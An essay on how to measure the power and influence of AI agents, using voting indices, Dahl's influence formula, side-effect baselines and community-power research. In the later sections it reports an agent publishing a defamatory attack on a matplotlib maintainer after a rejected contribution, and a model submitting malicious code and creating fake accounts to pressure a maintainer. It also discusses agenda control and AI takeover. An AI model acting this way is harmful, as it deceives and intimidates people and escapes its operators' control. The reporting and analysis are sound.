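An agent can hold permissions that give it no power, just as a voter can hold votes that give it none. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues apply the Banzhaf index to agents that share a task. In one case, three agents must complete three steps in order. Agent 1 may perform any step, while agents 2 and 3 may perform only the first two. A count of permissions gives the agents 3, 2 and 2. The Banzhaf index, scaled so that the scores add up to 1, gives them 1, 0 and 0, because agent 1 can finish the task alone and the others can't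 finish it without agent 1.

Suppose the firm now takes the first two permissions away from agent 1. Agents 2 and 3 keep the same permissions, but agent 1 needs help from one of them. The same calculation gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Agents 2 and 3 have gained power because agent 1's account changed, so an auditor who looked only at the accounts of agents 2 and 3 would miss the gain.

A zero here means only that the agent makes no difference to whether the others *can* finish the task. An agent permitted to perform the first two steps could still perform them badly, or slip something into the work that agent 1 passes on, and the index doesn't measure this. The index is also rather coarse. When Marino and colleagues remove agent 3's permission for the second step, agents 2 and 3 both still score zero, although agent 2 can now do more.

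### Gross and net

A holding can be usable and still take so much to maintain that little is left over. In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that this distorts most measures of national power. Indicators such as GDP and military spending are *gross*, meaning they add up a country's assets without subtracting what it must spend to police, protect and provide for its own people. A poor country with a very large population can have a big economy and a big army but need most of both at home. Beckley proposed measuring *net* resources instead, with GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough indicator.

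Two imaginary countries each produce $1 trillion a year. The first has 100 million people and the second has 10 million, so output per person is $10,000 in the first and $100,000 in the second. If it costs $6,000 a year to provide for each person, the first country has $400 billion left and the second has $940 billion. GDP ranks them as equals, Beckley's indicator puts the second ahead by a factor of ten, and direct subtraction puts it ahead by a factor of about 2.4. The indicator is therefore a crude substitute for subtraction, but it needs only two statistics, while subtraction needs to know what every government had to spend at home, and nobody has good figures for that in, say, 1850.

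Beckley tested the gross and net approaches on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and the net approach predicted the outcomes more accurately. Gross measures still have some predictive value. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) reports a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with the greater military strength and population won 71% of the time. A coin toss would pick the winner about half the time. The 71% may understate the advantage of being stronger, since a country that is sure to lose has good reason to give in without a war, and a study of wars omits those cases.

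Adding more totals to the count doesn't seem to help much. According to The American Interest, indexes built from many variables have almost always ranked countries in the same order as a single variable, such as GDP or energy consumption. One would expect this if the variables are all gross totals, because a large population raises nearly all of them.

Another problem with spending, as Kitchen points out, is that it measures inputs rather than results. A military budget rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt purchasing, none of which makes an army stronger. This year's budget also leaves out the ships and aircraft the country bought in earlier years.

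The same correction applies to an AI agent's budget. Suppose that $1.6 million of the purchasing agent's $2 million is already committed to signed contracts, and that company policy requires it to keep $300,000 in reserve. That leaves $100,000 it can direct, a twentieth of the figure in the inventory. The subtraction is easy here because budgets and commitments are both in dollars. An agent with write access to twelve databases may also have to maintain them, but there is no obvious way to subtract hours of maintenance from a number of permissions.

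### Unrealized power

An auditor who has made all these deductions still can't be sure which side will prevail. In his 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin noted that predictions based on resources often fail, and called this puzzle "the paradox of unrealized power". His examples include the influence of Israel, a small country, on American foreign policy.

Baldwin considers two explanations for why the stronger side can fail to get results. One is poor conversion, meaning that it had the means but lacked the skill or the will to use them effectively: "He had the cards but played them poorly." The other is that its means did not suit the task, like an excellent bridge hand at a poker table. If so, there is no paradox, because the analyst was wrong to judge that side stronger for that task.

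Baldwin favors the second explanation, because whether something is a resource depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack on the country that owns them, but they did not help rescue the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. In the wrong setting, a resource can become a liability. Baldwin remarks that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with a nuclear attack would be certain to lose. Oil and uranium were not resources until people had a use for them.

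An analyst should therefore name the target and the issue before counting resources. Baldwin thinks this makes the count more useful for prediction, even though it ties the count to one situation. It is easier to judge whether an architect has enough materials after learning whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

This argument applies less to money. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, so a total in dollars is informative even if we don't know what the owner wants. Baldwin calls this *fungibility*, the ease with which one resource can substitute for another. He expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats to be useful in many political situations, but he argues that no political resource is nearly as exchangeable as money is in a market. For example, a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't trade some of that ability for leadership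 of the developing world. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's budget is a fair guide to what it can buy, but a much poorer guide to whether it can change a manager's mind.

If an AI agent with a large budget achieves little because it lacks skill, the danger remains, because its owner could install a better model and keep the budget the same. A better model would do no better, however, if the budget is the wrong means for the task. One way for an auditor to find out which explanation is right is to give a more skilled agent the same holdings and the same task. Experiments that start several AI agents on equal budgets come close to doing this.

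Kitchen draws a different conclusion from the failures than Baldwin does, writing that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, even within that relationship. Kitchen treats power as a probability of prevailing, so the stronger side can lose and still have been the stronger side. That must be right for a single war, since a side with a 71% chance of winning will fail nearly three times in ten. But when the same resources fail repeatedly at the same kind of task, Baldwin's explanation seems better. Kitchen accepts much of Baldwin's explanation anyway, and rejects the idea of one overall quantity of national power.

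Following Baldwin's advice could take endless work because there are so many combinations of actor, target and issue. He answers by citing Harold and Margaret Sprout, who conceded that a complete assessment of all states would involve millions of combinations. Most of those are too unlikely to matter (their example is a military confrontation between Canada and the United States), and leaving them out makes the work manageable. A firm can likewise check whether the purchasing agent could use the $2 million for purposes such as paying an unapproved supplier or renting computers outside the firm's control, without working out everything else the money could do.

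### Is it enough to compare resources with other people's?

Keith Dowding, who denies that the vehicle fallacy is a fallacy, thinks a person's resources can measure their power when compared with other people's. *Power, Capability and Ableness* gives the example of money, whose power depends on how much other people have. At an auction, a bidder with $10,000 can outbid a rival who has $9,000 but not one who has $11,000. Anyone who knows both sums can work out who is able to win.

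Luxembourg is a good test of this reply because the simplest kind of comparison fails there. It had 1 of the 17 votes, half as many as Belgium. Both figures compare its holding with those of other countries and make it look as if Luxembourg had some power, but the voting rule gave it none. Working this out also requires the threshold of 12 and all the ways the other votes can combine.

Dowding can probably accept this. A note in the article says that resources can be identified with the rules of the game, meaning everything about a contest except what the players want. On that reading, Luxembourg's resource was its position in a voting system, which was worth nothing under one rule and 1/32 under the other. The reply then gives the correct result in both cases, but we can't find the value of that position by listing what Luxembourg had. We have to check what the position makes possible, group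 by group, which amounts to measuring the ability itself.

For an AI agent, this means an auditor needs the other agents' permissions and the approval rules as well as the agent's own account. The auditor can still collect these before the agent has done anything, so a relational measure keeps the main advantage of an inventory. But it takes much more work, because the number of groups to check for each agent rises from four with three agents to more than 500 million with 30.

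The agreement among Luxembourg and its neighbors is harder for Dowding to classify. He counts players' preferences, which determine which coalitions are likely to form, as luck. Luxembourg was therefore lucky if Belgium and the Netherlands simply tended to want what it wanted, but if the three had bound themselves to vote together, the agreement was arguably one of the rules, and so a resource. The historical record does not quite settle which it was. The EEC treaty expressly allowed the three to keep their union, but Mayer only assumes that they voted together in the Council.

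Some of Luxembourg's influence had nothing to do with its votes. In 1965 France began boycotting the Council's meetings. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, used his good relations with the other governments to keep them talking, and in 1966 he chaired the meetings that ended the crisis. He proposed that whenever a decision threatened a member's vital interests, negotiations should continue until everyone could accept the result. In practice this gave every country an informal veto, including Luxembourg, whose vote could never decide whether a Commission proposal passed.

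## How can an effect be credited to an agent?

A count of Luxembourg's votes would not capture Pierre Werner's diplomacy in 1966. A historian can credit him with the informal veto only by judging what the other five governments would have agreed without him, and they might have reached much the same settlement. Every measure of exercised influence depends on a similar comparison with what would have happened without the agent.

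### Dahl's formula

In 1957 Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned the comparison into arithmetic. A has power over B, on his definition, to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they were going to do that anyway. A police officer who makes the same drivers turn off does have power over them. The amount of power is

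M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B does x if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does x if A doesn't. If the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, M is 0.3. Dahl also imagined a student with a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 in 100 if Dahl threatens to fail him. That gives M = 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request sends the boy off swimming.

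*On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) says that Dahl's definition of power may still be the standard one, but objects that it is circular, because "can get" already means "has the power to get". Dahl's approach also invites the exercise fallacy, the mistake of equating power with its exercise, but that is much less of a problem for a flow measure, which is supposed to count only exercised influence.

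In practice, p₂ is hard to measure. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 senators by their influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know what the Senate did when a given senator stayed out of a question, but the records contained only votes, so they treated each vote as a sign of how the senator had lobbied beforehand. Dahl saw that a senator who never lobbies, but guesses which side will win and votes with it, would come out at the top of the ranking, and he called this the problem of the chameleon.

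An AI agent can also be a chameleon. If the reviewing agent endorses whichever quote the procurement manager already prefers, its advice will almost always match her decisions, but it will have no influence on them.

Dahl proposed watching what senators did before the vote, but admitted this was rarely possible. A firm can do better with software by running an experiment. Suppose the reviewing agent drafts 40 objections to quotes in a year, and the messaging system delivers a random 20 and holds back the rest. The manager changes supplier in 12 of the 20 cases where she received the objection and in 2 of the 20 where she didn't receive it. M, the difference between these rates, is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the delivered objections changed about 20 × 0.5 = 10 decisions. Counting every change that followed a delivered objection would have given 12.

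With so few cases, the 95% margin of error is about 0.25, so the true number could be from 5 to 15. The experiment also can't show which of the 12 changes would have happened anyway. Some of the objections that the firm held back were presumably right, so the experiment presumably did some harm.

### Three baselines

Researchers who study the side effects of AI have looked closely at what "otherwise" should mean. They want an agent to do its task without breaking things along the way, so they subtract a penalty from its reward that depends on how far the world has moved from some baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

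- the *starting state*, meaning the world as it was when the agent began;
- *inaction*, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted;
- *stepwise inaction*, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this one.

A small example, put together from their toy environments, gives a different total for each baseline. A restaurant's conveyor belt carries two dishes of sushi and a vase. Diners eat any sushi that reaches the end of the belt, and the vase will break if it gets there. The agent lifts the vase off, later puts it back on, and the vase breaks. The total is the number of items whose final state (eaten, broken or saved) differs from their state in the baseline.

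| Baseline | What the count compares | Changes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The end with the beginning | Two dishes eaten, vase broken | 3 |
| Inaction | The end with the end if the agent had never acted | None | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Each action with skipping that action | Vase saved, then vase broken | 2 |

The total of 3 includes the diners eating their lunch, which the agent did not cause. If the total is used as a penalty, this error can change the agent's behavior. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, two of the three penalties based on the starting state taught the agent to take the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

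The total of 0 does not show that the agent twice determined what happened to the vase. Using that total can also reward an agent for undoing its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Stepwise inaction leaves out the lunch and counts both of the agent's interventions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for a related reason: it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize an agent that does nothing.

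The disagreement between 0 and 2 is smaller than it looks. Let V₀ be the number of vases intact at the end if the agent never acts, V₁ the number if it stops after its first action, and so on. The stepwise effects, with their signs, add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀,

because everything in the middle cancels. The right-hand side is the effect measured against inaction. For the vase, saving it is +1 and breaking it is −1, so both baselines give 0. The stepwise total comes to 2 only if the count ignores the signs. So whoever picks between these two baselines is really deciding whether opposite effects should cancel. They should if the question is what the agent has left changed. If the question is how much influence it exercised, cancelling them seems wrong.

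This assumes the comparison looks far enough ahead. When the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is intact whether or not the agent acts. By the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would no longer save it, so a stepwise count that looks only one moment ahead gives 0. The fix is to simulate what follows with and without the latest action, keeping the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues' simulated planners looked nine steps ahead, which misses slower effects. Krakovna and colleagues include every later step but give distant ones less weight. Both methods need a model that can predict what happens after the agent stops, and no such model exists for a procurement department.

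Doing nothing can also be a strange baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the spill doesn't count as the agent's effect, because the crash would have spilled it too. By the same logic, the agent would be credited with preventing a crash at every bend. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one for every task. For an agent that runs a payroll, the natural comparison is probably the clerk or program that would otherwise have done the job.

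An agent's measured effect depends on which action counts as doing nothing, so it matters who chooses that default and when. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for an agent's risky actions roughly as an insurer would, under a contract that fixes the default for each situation in advance. Otherwise the agent's operator could wait to see the charge and then pick the default that made the agent's effect look smallest.

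### How researchers measure lobbying

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the three methods political scientists use to measure lobbyists' influence, each of which has a known error. They use these methods because they can't simulate a parliament or withhold a random half of the lobbyists' letters.

Process-tracing means following the chain from what a group wanted, through its meetings with officials, to the decision. It tends to underestimate influence. If the crucial conversation took place in private, a strict researcher finds a gap in the chain and concludes that the group had no influence. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much effect makes a group influential. Dür cites a study of an oil companies' forum that had successfully fought off a European compensation fund for oil spills. The study still concluded that the forum was not particularly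 influential, because it had affected only technical questions.

Asking the participants is much simpler, but it measures perceived influence. A lobby group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence. A manager might be just as unreliable about an AI agent's influence. She may be reluctant to admit that software changed her mind, or she may want to blame it for a decision that went badly.

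The remaining method compares outcomes with preferences, and it tends to overestimate influence, since a group can get what it wants for reasons unrelated to its lobbying, including luck. One version that Dür describes scores a group's influence on a government's position as

|ideal − initial position| − |ideal − final position|.

Suppose a lobby wants an emissions limit of 60, the ministry starts at 100, and the final position is 90. The lobby scores 10, because the gap between the ministry's position and the lobby's goal shrank from 40 to 30. It gets those 10 points even if public opinion alone moved the ministry. The score can also be too low: if a rival lobby would have pushed the limit up to 110 without the first lobby's opposition, the first lobby's real effect was 20.

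The ministry's initial position is the baseline here, as the starting state was in the conveyor belt example, and it fails for the same reason, because other people are also changing things. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that the baseline matters in this field too. Assessments of a group's success differed depending on whether they included a "reversion point", the policy that would apply without a new decision, although different ways of including it gave largely similar results.

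Dür recommends combining methods. If process-tracing underestimates influence and comparing preferences with outcomes overestimates it, the true amount may lie in between. Combining methods is reasonable as a general practice, but the emissions example shows that an agent's influence can exceed even the higher estimate, and Dür offers no rule for what to do when the methods disagree.

### Several agents, one effect

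Process-tracing should work better for AI agents than for lobbyists, because agents leave logs. Researchers have tested this on a narrower problem called *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible when a team of agents gets a task wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, had experts label the responsible agent and step, and tested how often language models could identify them. The best method that used only the logs named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time.

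Those logs were unusually complete, recording everything each agent received and produced. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspect step, to check what would have happened otherwise, raised step accuracy to 33.3%. That gain is disappointing, since rerunning the system amounts to a direct test of the baseline. The strongest models in the comparison, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

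Some of the difficulty is in the question, though. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 logs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. They had different baselines in mind. For example, one analyst might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper argues that several answers can be valid at once, and that models do much better at the task when the scoring allows for this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for low scores. It found that a model's internal activations often hold enough information to identify the responsible step even when its answer doesn't name that step.

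Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the blame assigned to each agent for a shared effect may not add up to the whole effect. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) examines a natural rule that blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, given what the others did. Suppose two agents let a mistaken $10,000 payment go through. If one objection would have stopped it, either agent could have saved the whole sum, so the rule blames each for $10,000 and the total is $20,000. If stopping it took two objections, neither agent could have saved anything alone, so the total is $0.

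The *Shapley value*, a standard tool from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents might have changed their behavior. It assigns each agent $5,000 in both cases, so the shares add up to the loss. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) also divides a joint penalty among robots according to what would have happened if each had acted differently. But an equal split is a convention, and no further evidence about the payment could show that $5,000 is correct. An auditor who adds up the influence of many agents should use a rule like this mainly to avoid counting the same dollar twice.

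### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

People also contribute to an agent's effects. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to take part in any new contribution. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent had researched his past work, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologized.

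The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published, and said they gave the agent very little guidance, mostly short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The statement also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not". The file that defined the agent's personality told it to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had been added, and the agent could edit the file itself.

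In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. Outsiders can't check this, because the only available activity logs cover the agent's actions on the code-hosting site GitHub and omit the operator's messages. An auditor who credits an agent only with what nobody told it to do would have to count the blog post as 0.75, which looks odd but is more honest than counting it as 1.

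Even if the post was entirely the agent's idea, it isn't obvious what the post achieved. The agent's code stayed out of matplotlib, and Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual". Judged by the agent's apparent aim, its influence was zero, or negative if the attack hardened the maintainers against similar contributions. But its influence was large if measured by the attention it drew. The story went viral, and within an hour or two someone had created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. Ars Technica withdrew an article on the affair because it contained quotes made up by an AI, as reported in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

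None of that would have happened if the agent had never acted, so all of it counts as the agent's influence when the baseline is inaction. Crediting the agent with a newsroom's mistake seems absurd, since other people's decisions came in between. But if an auditor stopped counting at the first human decision, the reviewing agent would get no credit for its influence, all of which runs through the manager's decisions. Dahl's formula, which credits the agent with however much its post raised the probability of each result, is better in principle. But for a one-off event like this, nobody can estimate the probabilities with and without the post with any confidence.

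The effects may not be over. Shambaugh wonders what will happen when a future employer has a chatbot review his job application and it finds the post. A count of effects through the end of February would not include that. Neither would the agent's log, which can record that a post went up but not what readers did afterwards.

### Attempts that fail

In July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, spilled over into a real software project. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

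A flow measure that counts harm done would therefore give the model a zero for the incident, while a count of attempts would not. The zero is accurate, but it is weak evidence about what the model could do. If an attack works one time in ten, an agent that tries it ten times will still fail every time with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The attempt may also have failed because the maintainer was alert, in which case it might succeed against a busier one. Even without causing harm, the attempt may have had an effect, such as taking up somebody's afternoon.

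An evaluation should report attempts and effects as separate counts. If they were added together, an agent that tries a hundred times and changes nothing would outrank one that tries twice and succeeds both times.

### What a flow measure has to state

A bare figure such as "ten decisions changed" can't be checked or compared until whoever reports it has stated five choices.

If effects arrive late, the *period* needs two end dates, one for counting actions and a later one for observing their effects. The *baseline* should be fixed before anyone sees the results, as in the insurance proposal.

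The *unit* of measurement can hide large differences. One penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested depends on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Counting successes has a similar flaw. Dür points out that a lobby group that wins on 20% of issues looks weak, even though it may have won on every issue it cared about.

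Choosing whose outcomes count is separate from choosing the unit. Dahl observed that persuading 49 undergraduates to support a policy is hardly the same as persuading 49 senators. He also compared himself, able to bring ten students to a Friday exam, with the New Haven police, who could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying their parking time. He thought one could say who had more power only if one was ready to treat the two groups as comparable. The insurance proposal settles the matter with a list of what counts, which includes financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties and leaves out the agent's internal reasoning.

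The report should state whether failed attempts count and, if so, list them separately. For the reviewing agent, an entry might read: "The agent delivered 20 objections from January to December, and we tracked their effects until the following March. Compared with similar objections withheld at random, they changed about 10 of the procurement manager's supplier choices (95% range 5 to 15). About 10 objections changed nothing."

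## What does a record of effects leave out?

An entry like the reviewing agent's covers only what its messages changed. It would not show that suppliers quoted more honestly because they knew the agent was reading, or that the agent could have stopped a contract and didn't. American sociologists and political scientists argued about gaps like these from the 1950s to the 1980s, in a debate over who held power in American cities. The two best-known studies used different methods and reached opposite conclusions.

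### Atlanta and New Haven

For his 1953 book, *Community Power Structure*, the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked who had a reputation for power in Atlanta. According to Domhoff's essay *Atlanta*, Hunter gathered 175 names of leaders in business, government, civic groups and local society. A panel of 14 well-informed professionals picked out the top leaders, and Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes. He interviewed 27 of them and asked whom they considered most important. Only five people from outside the list received four or more nominations. Most of those named were owners, top executives and corporate lawyers, and Hunter concluded that they settled the city's policies among themselves before the public heard of them.

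For *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl reconstructed decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people, to see who prevailed. He recorded who had started successful proposals and who had blocked proposals. The decisions concerned party nominations, public schools and urban redevelopment, which meant clearing and rebuilding parts of the city, largely with federal money.

Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* reports many of the counts but disputes nearly all the conclusions Dahl drew from them. Dahl listed 238 "economic notables", such as company heads, large property owners and bank directors, and 231 families of "social notables", who had attended the local debutante ball. Only 24 people were in both groups. No economic notable took part in any of eight school decisions between 1953 and 1959. In redevelopment, notables participated 27 times as often as chance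 would predict, but they were only 10% of the participants. According to a summary of Dahl's *Who Governs?* on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, the main sources of redevelopment proposals from 1950 to 1958 were the mayor and his development administrator. Dahl concluded that the economic notables were one group among many.

Domhoff replies that Yale University and downtown businesses had backed redevelopment earlier and harder than anyone else. Dahl began work in 1957, when the mayor, Richard Lee, ran almost all of the program, and Dahl relied on what Lee and his aides told him. If Domhoff is right, the period Dahl counted started too late. Domhoff openly sides with Hunter, but he worked from archives that Dahl had not used.

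Hunter's method has some independent support. M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist from Dahl's camp, repeated the study in Atlanta, and 23 of Hunter's top 27 names came up again. That overlap shows only that reputations last, but Jennings also found that most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one of the issues he studied. *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* (1969) rates Dahl's methods far above Hunter's but finds Dahl's results in some ways not very different from those of researchers who thought an elite ruled.

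### Power in reserve

A count of successes leaves out unused power, and concluding that someone with no successes has no power is the exercise fallacy. Dahl had already responded to this objection in 1958 by distinguishing a group's potential for control from its actual control. The American military could probably impose a dictatorship if all its members wanted one, but they don't, so it would be odd to say that the military governs the country.

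A record of effects is a good way to tell who governs, but a bank deciding whether to let an AI agent make payments needs to know what the agent could do.

Dahl's theory also contains a reply that helps the bank more. He thought that most people have spare political resources, which he called "slack", and use them when something threatens their interests. So a researcher who studies decisions that matter to a group should see the group use its reserves. But Dahl himself wrote that most social notables and many economic notables in the city sent their children to private schools and had little interest in the public ones, so their absence from the eight school decisions is weak evidence about what they could have done. Redevelopment was a much better test because it concerned the value of downtown property.

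Even an agent with a strong interest in an outcome may leave no record of using its power over it. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes a farmer who has a rainmaking machine and needs rain today. She will switch the machine on if the sky stays clear, but it rains anyway and the machine stays idle. She could have ensured rain on any day she liked, but the record of what she caused is empty. Similarly, an AI agent instructed to pay the wages if the clerk hasn't done so by five o'clock would have no payments in its log after a year in which the clerk always paid on time.

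### Anticipated reactions

Sometimes an actor does nothing because others have already done what they think it wants. The political scientist Carl Friedrich named this the *rule of anticipated reactions* in a 1937 book.

New Haven's redevelopment program under Mayor Lee may be an example. It had a Citizens Action Commission with 25 members and more than 400 people on its committees, many of them prominent in business and society. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki, the commission rarely opposed Lee. It may have been a rubber stamp, but its record would look the same if Lee brought it only proposals that he expected it to accept. In that case, the notables would have shaped the program without proposing or blocking anything.

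A defender of counting effects can answer that a plan changed in advance is still an effect, and that a researcher can ask the mayor's staff what they dropped and why. But the researcher has to study the people who adjusted, and the powerful actor's own record won't show who they are.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 quotes used to leave out a delivery charge, and the reviewing agent objected to all 30. Suppliers learn this, and soon only 3 in 100 leave it out. The agent's objections fall by 90%, and so does the count of changed decisions, even though the agent now affects far more quotes than it objects to. The experiment that delivers a random half of the agent's messages would not reveal this, because suppliers react to the agent's presence rather than to any particular message. It would be better to compare these quotes with those the same suppliers send to buyers without such an agent.

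The expectations behind such adjustments can also be false. In one of Abizadeh's cases, a gangster's men obey because they fear his revenge, and they would still obey if he had lost the ability to take revenge without their noticing. Likewise, an agent can keep its influence after losing its permissions, for as long as other people think it still has them.

### Questions that never reach a decision

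Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that Dahl had studied only questions that came up for decision. Someone who keeps a question from coming up gets their way, but a count of decisions misses it. They called this a second face of power. In Atlanta, for example, 23 of the 26 business leaders who answered Hunter's question about the city's main issues named a downtown growth plan, while Black leaders named schools and housing. A researcher who took the list of issues from the business leaders would never have examined schools or housing.

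The same worry applies to New Haven. *Power in New Haven* (1972) says that Dahl almost entirely ignored the city's Black residents, and cites a critic who found no Black decision-maker there between 1950 and 1957. The city had serious riots in the late 1960s, so some residents evidently had grievances that the decisions of the 1950s did not reflect.

Dahl's defenders replied that infinitely many things fail to happen and nobody can study them all. Comparing places is one way to narrow the search. In 1971 Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring steel towns in Indiana, both badly polluted. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, and Gary waited until 1962. US Steel dominated Gary and hardly had to say anything on the subject. Since the question had come up in East Chicago by 1949, it could have come up earlier in Gary too, and we need to explain why it didn't.

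Another way to look for hidden power is to include in the sample, from the start, issues that drew little public attention. *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power* (Schumaker, 1991) studied 29 issues in Lawrence, Kansas, including routine matters and "nonissues" as well as public controversies. It still found that economic elites had less influence than elected representatives and citizens. So looking for hidden power doesn't always reveal it, though this evidence comes from one college town in the 1980s.

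Steven Lukes added a third face of power in 1974, arguing that a powerful actor may shape what people want, so that they never have a grievance for it to suppress. This is the hardest kind of power to measure, because asking people what they would have chosen otherwise no longer gives a reliable baseline. Recording a manager's preferences before she starts working with an AI agent is a partial remedy, but it won't show whether she changed her mind because the agent manipulated her or because the agent was right.

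Agenda control is easy to build into software by accident, since people often ask AI agents to shorten lists. Suppose three managers choose a supplier by majority vote and rank the candidates as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Manager 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Manager 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. An agent that has no vote now cuts the list to two names. If it leaves out Z, X wins. If it leaves out X, Y wins, and if it leaves out Y, Z wins. The agent can produce any result it likes, and every vote is a genuine 2–1 majority of humans. (The rankings are chosen to make this work. If all three managers preferred X, the agent could stop X but could not make any supplier it wanted win against X in an open vote.)

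*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the US research institute RAND, treats this kind of influence as one of three ways AI can reduce people's collective control, along with removing humans from decisions and giving AI systems a share in them. The model uses *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it could not settle the choice without every one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who is in them. At the end of the process they describe, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This could also be true of a human dictatorship, so it matters who the members are.

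In the supplier example, any two managers form a minimal coalition for choosing between the names they are given. An auditor who applied the three metrics only to that vote would find three pairs of managers and no coalition that included the AI agent, whichever name it had removed. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that evaluations also measure when AI systems shape which alternatives reach human decision-makers. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people may not know about the options an AI has excluded, because those options are "not there anymore".

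Unlike a student of city politics, a firm can keep the full list of quotes and put some of the excluded ones back at random to see whether the managers choose them. But this test covers only the options that were recorded, so it misses any supplier that the agent never invited to bid.

### Luck and the chameleon

Counting successes can also credit an actor with power it does not have. The political philosopher Brian Barry used *luck* for the probability that an actor gets what it wants without trying, and *decisiveness* for the increase in that probability if it tries. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out these definitions. An actor's success rate when it tries is the sum of the two, and decisiveness is Dahl's M applied to whatever the actor wants.

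Here are three invented agents that advise a committee.

| | Gets its way without trying (luck) | Gets its way when it tries | Difference (decisiveness) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backs whatever is about to win | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Usually agrees with the committee | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Usually disagrees with the committee | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

A count of successes ranks the agents in the reverse order of their influence. The agent in the top row is Dahl's chameleon. Dahl also worried about the *satellite*, a senator who always follows one powerful colleague and so gets the same score as the leader. A software agent that copies another agent's recommendations would likewise get the same score as that agent.

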